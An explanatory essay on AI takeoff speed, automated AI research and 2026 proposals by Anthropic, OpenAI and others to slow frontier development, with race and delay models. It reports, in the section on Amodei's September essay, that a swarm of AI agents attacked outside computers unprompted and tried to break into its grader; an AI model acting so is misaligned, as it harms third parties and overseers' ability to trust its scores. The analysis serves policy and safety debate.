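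But the ceiling of nine comes from how Luuk defines intelligence. A real superintelligence might think of hypotheses that the other system never would, run many tests at once or invent a cheaper test. Luuk also accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital fields, and much of AI research is digital. So physical trials are a better reason to expect delays in medicine or weapons than in AI itself, and they could slow what a superintelligence does in the world without delaying its arrival.

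In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations have to rearrange their work around it and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, AGI or something like it is already here, but the world is much the same apart from a boom in data centres. In her essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about extinction expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. Some think automated science would only keep progress from slowing down.

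Davidson also thought AI would take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to nearly all, much longer than it would take to become able to do them. This assumes that AI does what people want. If it doesn't, its effects could grow very suddenly once it acts without permission. AI companies also face far fewer obstacles to using AI in their own research than hospitals face to using it on patients, so adoption could be slow everywhere except in AI research, where the feedback loop is.

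A software explosion might also produce something narrower than superintelligence. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common inference that AI good at everything would arrive soon after AI research is automated. He points out that the industry has increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. AI could get better at raising its successors' scores on research benchmarks without becoming much better at politics or biology. This would make takeoff less dangerous, but it's unclear how narrow AI would remain, since skill at designing learning algorithms should eventually help it learn other things.

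### A new kind of AI

Bottlenecks are a reason to expect a slower takeoff if future AI resembles today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that future AI won't resemble them. He thinks there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet, and he takes the human brain as proof that it exists. Once somebody finds it, he expects that a far more powerful kind of AI that needs far less compute would appear suddenly in one place, and that nobody would be prepared.

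On this view, the amount of compute in use is a poor guide to how fast takeoff will be. Chips that companies bought for language models would become an enormous overhang as soon as someone had a method that needed only a few of them. OpenAI's strategy would then backfire, because scaling up language models faster would leave more chips available for the new method. People would also learn less from language models about the system that mattered.

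The brain is evidence that intelligence can run on little power, but not that people will find its principles all at once. Early versions of a new method are often worse than mature versions of the old one, and developers might spend years improving them. This is Christiano's old argument that slightly worse versions come first. Byrnes's scenario is also compatible with long timelines, since nobody knows when the discovery will come, and speeding up work on a different approach may hardly affect the date.

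### OpenAI's continuous view

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected the kind of sudden change that Byrnes describes. The company had seen AGI as a discontinuous moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI concluded from this that if progress is discontinuous, a company can only practise for the decisive moment, so it should treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. It gave the example of GPT-2, a language model that it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, it said, people learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one, so releasing systems helps safety. It added that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.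 It also accepted that some future models might be too risky for general release, and suggested that it could limit those to trusted users or controlled settings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* presents this as a significant revision and notes that it suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. But Altman had already argued for gradual deployment in 2023. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, also disputed the company's account of GPT-2. He said its staged release was already an example of learning by gradual deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time.

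In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, called OpenAI's message about the pace of AGI confusing and asked OpenAI to be clearer. The complaint is fair, because continuous progress can still be very fast. In the example with r = 1.2 and a six-month start, progress is continuous, but the sixth doubling takes three months and the eleventh takes six weeks. If a company needs three months of public use to find out what is wrong with a system, by the eleventh doubling that system would be two generations old before the company found its problems.

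Altman's own remarks about speed were also hard to reconcile. Early in 2025 he said that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible than before. In June, in the blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that takeoff had already started and described AI's help to researchers as an early form of recursive self-improvement. In 2023 he had treated takeoff as starting with the first AGI, so either he now thought that AGI, or something close enough, had arrived, or he was using "takeoff" differently. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* later suggested that safety research could help people decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement. This does not fit easily with the idea that takeoff, in the sense that matters for safety, was already well under way.

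### What developers and economists measured in 2026

AI did much more AI research in 2026 than in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, collected some of the evidence in *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter, Import AI. It reports that leading models could do tasks that would take a person about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. Clark pointed out that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours.

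The figures rose eightfold, tenfold and ninefold in successive years. This growth is extremely fast, but the yearly factor is roughly steady, and a strong feedback loop should make it rise. The doubling in early 2026 comes from comparing two models over a short period, so it can't show whether the yearly factor has begun to rise.

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. Code output per person had grown eightfold by 2026. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures progress directly, because a company can write eight times as much code without finding eight times as many good ideas.

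Anthropic's automation index is more direct evidence of how far AI research has been automated. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress. The index is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

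These two findings are consistent. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest in sequence at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the speed this way. But the speedup grows more steeply as AI does more of the work. At 90%, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, if chips and data didn't hold it back. So a small effect at 26% is weak evidence about what full automation would do.

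Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he looked at how OpenAI's models performed on the company's real research tasks and judged their performance to be flat. This counts against the idea that better scores on other tests already mean much better research, though the results again come from a developer.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They ask whether progress would accelerate if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. This is a useful test because AI can also improve faster simply because companies spend more. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates on its own if

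a + b × c > 1

The elasticity of new improvements in algorithms with respect to existing algorithms is a, the elasticity of those improvements with respect to AI capability is b, and the elasticity of capability with respect to better algorithms is c. When ideas get harder to find, a is small or even negative, so AI's contribution, b × c, must be larger for the sum a + b × c to reach the threshold. In Forethought's notation, this sum is 1 + β(r − 1) once AI does all the research. The case with r = 1.2 and β = 1 therefore gives 1.2, just above the threshold.

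Cunningham and colleagues then measured capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A rough calculation from the speed-ups reported for AI engineers gives a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a ten-point improvement makes research about 2.4 times as productive, but reaching the threshold would require an increase to about four times.

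So the loop does not seem to have been strong enough to sustain itself in 2026. But the 9% would only have to rise by two-thirds for that to change, and Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that it has been rising. The estimate also relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be inaccurate, and assumes that research speeds up as much as the engineers' work does. In a 2026 note for METR, which measures AI capabilities, two of the researchers called the calibration a very loose first draft. They considered several bottlenecks that might cut an acceleration short, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

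Better data could narrow this down. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how much the companies spend on staff, data and compute for experiments, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders can measure some of this from published models. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2 on a standard measure of prediction fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. But companies would be the first to see an acceleration, in their unreleased systems.

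A September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Clark, cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. Progress would not need to accelerate for this to happen. Three months of work is about 500 hours, or roughly 42 times the twelve-hour tasks of early 2026. If task length grew fivefold a year, well below the recent rate, AI would reach 500 hours in about two years and four months, around the middle of 2028. The extrapolation could fail, because long projects need judgement that shorter tasks don't test. But the lack of a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026 is not much evidence against automated research by 2028, or against a fast takeoff once it arrives.

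## Developers call for slower progress, 2026

OpenAI's 2023 plan was to move quickly while AI was weak and slow down later, at a point the company did not specify. In the summer of 2026 many people inside the leading companies concluded that this point was close or had already come. They worried mainly about the speed of takeoff, because they thought the companies would soon automate AI research.

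### The employees' statement

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement whose website lists 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warns that automated AI research might accelerate progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone at once. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, so that people could deliberately "pace" AI, which means slowing its progress without stopping it.

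The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. A person who expected never to need a slowdown could still sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees wanted slower progress in July. Some did, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who commented that people had to coordinate to slow the race if they were to survive. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supported the request but thought that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

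Developers have good reason to ask for verification tools first. Suppose developing a reliable way to check what a data centre is doing takes two years, and automating AI research takes one. If governments start work on the tools only when the danger is obvious, they will have no means of enforcing a slowdown when they most need it.

By mid-August, the AI frontier already looked unusually quiet. Siegler (2026) compared it to a motor race under a caution flag in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, though no companies had formally agreed to slow down. The White House was planning to vet the strongest models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea.

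### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees' statement and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down now. Anthropic had always said it would invest heavily in safety while building powerful AI. Amodei now thought this was not enough, and that capabilities had to grow more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers without being told to and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take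 over much of the internet.

He thought that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent them on alignment. The two reasons do not establish this, the essay's most important claim, because neither shows how long it will take to improve current methods. The incident is evidence that those methods sometimes produce badly behaved agents, and the acceleration is evidence that there is little time left to improve them.

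Faster AI progress might reduce the need for extra time, because AI can speed up safety research too. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that AI will contribute a lot to alignment and monitoring, but he thinks this progress is unlikely to keep up if AI also starts finding fundamental improvements in how to train models. He considers such improvements conceivable as early as 2027.

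Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI promised to match it.

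### Whether 2023 was too early

Amodei also wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

OpenAI's 2023 strategy rested on the premise that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Hadshar and Davidson's argument needed only that difference in value, but Amodei goes further and suggests that the early months were worth almost nothing. He is probably right about research on swarms of agents, because nobody could have observed in GPT-4 the kind of conduct that alarmed him in 2026.

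Amodei's claim is much less convincing for other work. Soares and the alignment researchers Alexander spoke to in 2023 thought existing models offered plenty to study. Institutions also need time. The 2023 pause letter asked for systems to track large amounts of compute, and three years later the employees' statement said the world still lacked the tools to pace AI development. Work on those tools did not have to wait for better models. Amodei himself says society needs more time for public deliberation, which is also possible without advanced agents.

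Even if extra time in 2023 would have been of little use, that alone was not a reason to refuse a pause. Amodei's case against the earlier pause must also show that it would have done some harm, such as a lost lead, a build-up of unused chips or delayed cures. A six-month delay in 2023 would have been a mistake if it used up six months of delay that developers could otherwise have had in 2026. But if progress had simply resumed where it stopped, everything would have happened six months later, and people could still have slowed down again when the models became more interesting.

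His reasoning could also justify postponing a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's. He avoids this conclusion because he thinks disastrous abilities may be less than a year away. Someone who expects them in 2035 could accept everything he says about bacteria and conclude that 2026 is also too early.

### Why companies don't slow down alone

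Amodei wanted a year or two of time, but he estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. No single company could take that much time without losing its lead. Even a company that cares only about safety might keep going because it thinks its rivals are more reckless.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defends Anthropic on these grounds. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, a 60% chance if a rival does, and a 90% chance if both slow down. Suppose also that each is equally likely to finish first if both keep going. The table gives the company's estimate of the chance that AI goes well.

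| | Rival keeps going | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps going** | 70% | 80% |
| **Company slows down** | 60% | 90% |

The company should do whatever it expects its rival to do. With these numbers, slowing down is better if the rival is more than 50% likely to slow down too. Evaluators inside both companies could make a large difference by giving each company better evidence that the other was keeping its word. But the rival may have the same flattering opinion of itself. If neither trusts the other, both keep going, and both think the result is worse than it had to be.

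Trust is not enough if companies also care about winning. Suppose being first is worth as much to a company as a 30-point increase in the chance that AI goes well. If its rival slows down, continuing is worth 110 points to the company, while slowing down too is worth 105, because it would then have only an even chance of being first. The company would therefore continue whatever the rival did, even if it could verify everything the rival did. Somebody would have to impose a penalty for breaking the agreement.

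Countries have the same problem, with larger stakes and less access to each other's data centres. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much it gains by winning, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, each may want to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader may pause while the follower sprints to overtake it. The article places Amodei's essay in the last category because he wants America to slow down while using export controls to keep China behind. In the model, though, the follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips doesn't make it stop.

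Verification is harder between countries, too. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. Amodei took the Cold War limits on missiles as a model for a speed limit on AI's self-improvement. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions.

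### A law and a six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his proposals into an outline for American legislation. It has five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations must test and audit these models.
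3. Independent evaluators must have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit must prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. The government must pace the frontier by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved accordingly.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's CEO wanted federal law to set a minimum standard that individual states could exceed. Under his proposal, companies that obeyed the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

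The fourth principle is the most direct attempt to slow takeoff. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait matters more as AI research gets faster. Suppose the first generation of AI takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the last. Ten generations would then take about a year. If each had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, the nine waits would add about 27 months. A company could keep working with its older models during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

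A developer might also try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none "significantly" greater than the last. The limit applies to a model's use in research, which outsiders can't easily observe without access to the company, so it depends heavily on the third principle.

Anthropic adopted a weaker version as an experiment, with a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. In the example above, this would add about four months instead of 27. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that someone would have to steal to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and he promised a longer one if the work was not good enough by January.

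*OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computers. These measures would be valuable even if the delay achieved little. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the lost time. One reader of the announcement asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing the original schedule.

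Evaluators were supposed to settle such questions. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, which is considerably more than outsiders could do before. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that either Anthropic or OpenAI has given evaluators everything an employee would see, because even a well-intentioned company has trade secrets to protect.

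### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and work on its next Astra model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a joint slowdown. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The pause did not last long. By early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, according to *AI #197*, Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter.

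A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still thought building smarter AI was imperative, but wanted to limit how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles: the limit should rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers should have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

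Any such limit requires a way to measure intelligence. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

A lower value means better predictions. The middle column of the table shows OpenAI's figures converted into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

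| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Transformative, but not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can understand and monitor AI much better. One suitable condition for crossing it would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning. Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure for setting the limit. A compute limit might miss a software intelligence explosion, but better pretraining methods would still lower perplexity.

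Perplexity would miss other kinds of progress, though. Pachocki admits that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also by Mowshowitz, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. An agreement in 2023 not to lower perplexity much below GPT-4's would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time. The figures are also hard to compare between companies, since OpenAI calculates them on its own internal code.

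OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should set limits on AI. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on agreement among developers and does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei thinks companies cannot regulate themselves adequately and wants the law to set limits. If companies care a good deal about winning, as in the second version of the race example, Anthropic's approach is more likely to work.

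### Many years instead of one or two

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the response of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had been studying pacing for months. The group supports evaluators, mandatory testing and waiting periods, but thinks Amodei's programme is far too small. It expects people to need many years, even with AI's help, to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so an adequate slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

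Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment takes. American companies could perhaps delay by a year on their own if that is enough, but they could not delay by ten, even if they all cooperated sincerely. Amodei doesn't argue in detail that the shorter period would be enough, and AI Futures can't demonstrate that it wouldn't be. Anyone who is unsure should give considerable weight to the possibility that a long delay is needed, because preparing for one takes time and underestimating how long it must be could be fatal.

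AI Futures wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes the agreement AI Futures prefers. AI Futures would also accept Plan S, an international agreement proposed by MIRI. Under its Plan B, America would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. America would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The aim throughout is to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten human survival until people know how to build it safely.

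Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, values the benefits of AI and believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His fear about authoritarian states is an objection to a pause by America alone, and has little force against a verified pause that includes China. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a verified pause of that kind. If he would not, he would have to justify his refusal with his other two reasons, and people who favour a halt dispute that developers can build AI safely.

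AI Futures also disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. His fifth principle allows a more capable model if its safety has improved enough, but experts cannot yet measure safety improvements reliably, so regulators would have to make difficult judgements under pressure from the company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two of Lifland's colleagues, proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would verify this. In one example, a company cuts this share from 64% to 19% and uses the freed chips mostly to serve customers and partly for safety research. The company has less reason to resist the limit because it can sell more of its present services.

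Larsen and Dean estimate that a strict cap could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they see mainly as time to negotiate a more durable agreement. The cap would still let companies run chips to serve customers, and a company that abandoned the agreement could switch those chips back to research overnight. The chips would therefore create the kind of overhang that worried people in the 2023 pause debate, even though they were in use.

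### Washington and Beijing

The US government did not welcome calls to slow down. Within three days of the September essay, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", and he said whoever won AI would win. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In the race model, beliefs like these leave the least room for agreement, because a country that expects to lose everything by coming second will accept almost any risk to win.

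The administration did accept some related measures. It arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and on 29 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump and six technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither the hotline nor the accord limits the pace of AI. By the end of November, Lotz thought political power in Washington was about to shift, and calls for new restrictions were growing.

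The reaction from China was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global AI governance. This reading has some basis, since Amodei asks for both tighter export controls and cooperation. He might answer that America needs a secure lead before it can slow down. But a Chinese official who hears that his country should stay behind and stop trying to catch up has little reason to agree.

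Still, if American AI companies slowed down, they might not lose their lead as quickly as people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and pick up ideas from published research and gossip. The article compares this to a cyclist saving energy by riding close behind another. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

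It concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might not shrink the lead at all, though it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. If the estimates are right, America could begin to slow down without waiting for a treaty. The estimates don't show that America could slow down for many years, because Chinese developers would keep making some progress of their own and would keep benefiting from following American developers until they caught up.

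### Antitrust law and commercial motives

American companies might break the law by agreeing to slow down together. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. This antitrust risk makes the race problem worse, since a company may slow down alone, losing ground to its rivals, but takes a legal risk if it first makes sure that they will slow down too.

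Amodei wants the government to remove this obstacle. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and think safety talks can take place under a different structure. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid this obstacle, because the companies would not have to agree with one another. Amodei calls such regulation the most effective method, because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

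Other critics think the leading companies would profit from regulation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would drive out new competitors, which can't afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic is to pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, a billion dollars over five years. Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler argued half a century earlier that industries often seek regulation because it protects them.

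The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Audits and mandatory tests cost small companies a larger share of their income, so they could protect Anthropic. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly restricts the leading companies, which in late 2026 were Anthropic and OpenAI, and gives their competitors time to catch up. A limit on everyone's rate of progress restrains the leaders but may also keep them ahead.

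The political communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, and sees this as a reason not to trust the companies' own arrangements (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In a newsletter summary of the piece (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

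That listing took place on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the largest amount on record. Eleven days later Anthropic announced its six-week delay, and its shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently did not think the delay would harm the company much. A delay long enough to satisfy AI Futures would be much harder for Anthropic, because it now has public shareholders who paid for its future growth.

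## Models of when delay lowers risk, 2026

Amodei wanted an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, and AI Futures wanted many years. Both relied on judgements about how much safer a given delay would make people. In 2026 Nick Bostrom and the economist Li Gan built models to work out what such judgements imply.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. If so, each month of delay means about five million more deaths. This is the most direct argument for short timelines, and it doesn't depend on takeoff speed or compute overhang. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient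 with severe heart disease. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because people now alive will die anyway if superintelligence isn't built.

In his simplest model, people launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

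(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live with superintelligence. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The same test would then approve a launch certain to kill 97 of every hundred people if the other three lived 1,400 years each, because their total of 4,200 years is more than the 4,000 that the hundred would otherwise have had. Few people would accept this. Bostrom doesn't offer the test as a policy, and some of his later models allow for people who value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth.

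### How long to wait

People could also wait for a safer launch. Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the risk by the same proportion each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate. The best time to wait, in years, is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, and r is the continuous rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch threshold is about 19%, so people who face a 20% risk should wait eight months. The table shows some of his other results.

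| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The modeled optimal delay before launch is short when safety research is fast, because a few years are enough to make the needed progress. It is often short when research is very slow too, because people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes. With 1% safety progress a year, the optimum is to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

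Other assumptions about what people value can change this last answer. Someone who discounts future years by 3% a year should wait 29 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, they should launch at once. If they also dislike taking risks with their lives, to a degree Bostrom takes from health economics research, they should wait about four years.

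The best length of delay also depends heavily on the death rate, and Bostrom's figure is too high for short delays. He uses 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because the average person has about 40 years left. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than a constant rate of 2.5% implies. With the actual rate, the best delay for people who face a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less because today's population is ageing.

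### Reaching AGI quickly and pausing there

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before anyone can build AGI from the time between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then study the real system and use its help. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25% a year for one year, at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and at 2% a year after that.

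If AGI is five years away and the risk is 50% now and falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause after reaching AGI is 1.3 years. If the risk starts at 20%, it is about nine months. These results depend heavily on the assumed schedule of progress. A pause of 1.3 years ends exactly when the period of 25% progress does, and in many of his other scenarios the best pause is 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes that progress slows.

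If people could also bring AGI forward, they often should. In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, and the risk is 20% now and falls by 5% a year. Without hurrying, people would reach AGI in ten years, pause for 0.3 years and launch at a risk of about 8.3%. If they could build AGI today and pause for 1.3 years, they would launch at about 10.5%, accepting about two more percentage points of risk to launch nine years earlier. At Bostrom's death rate, a fifth of the people now alive would die in those nine years. At the actual rate, about 7% would die, which still favours hurrying.

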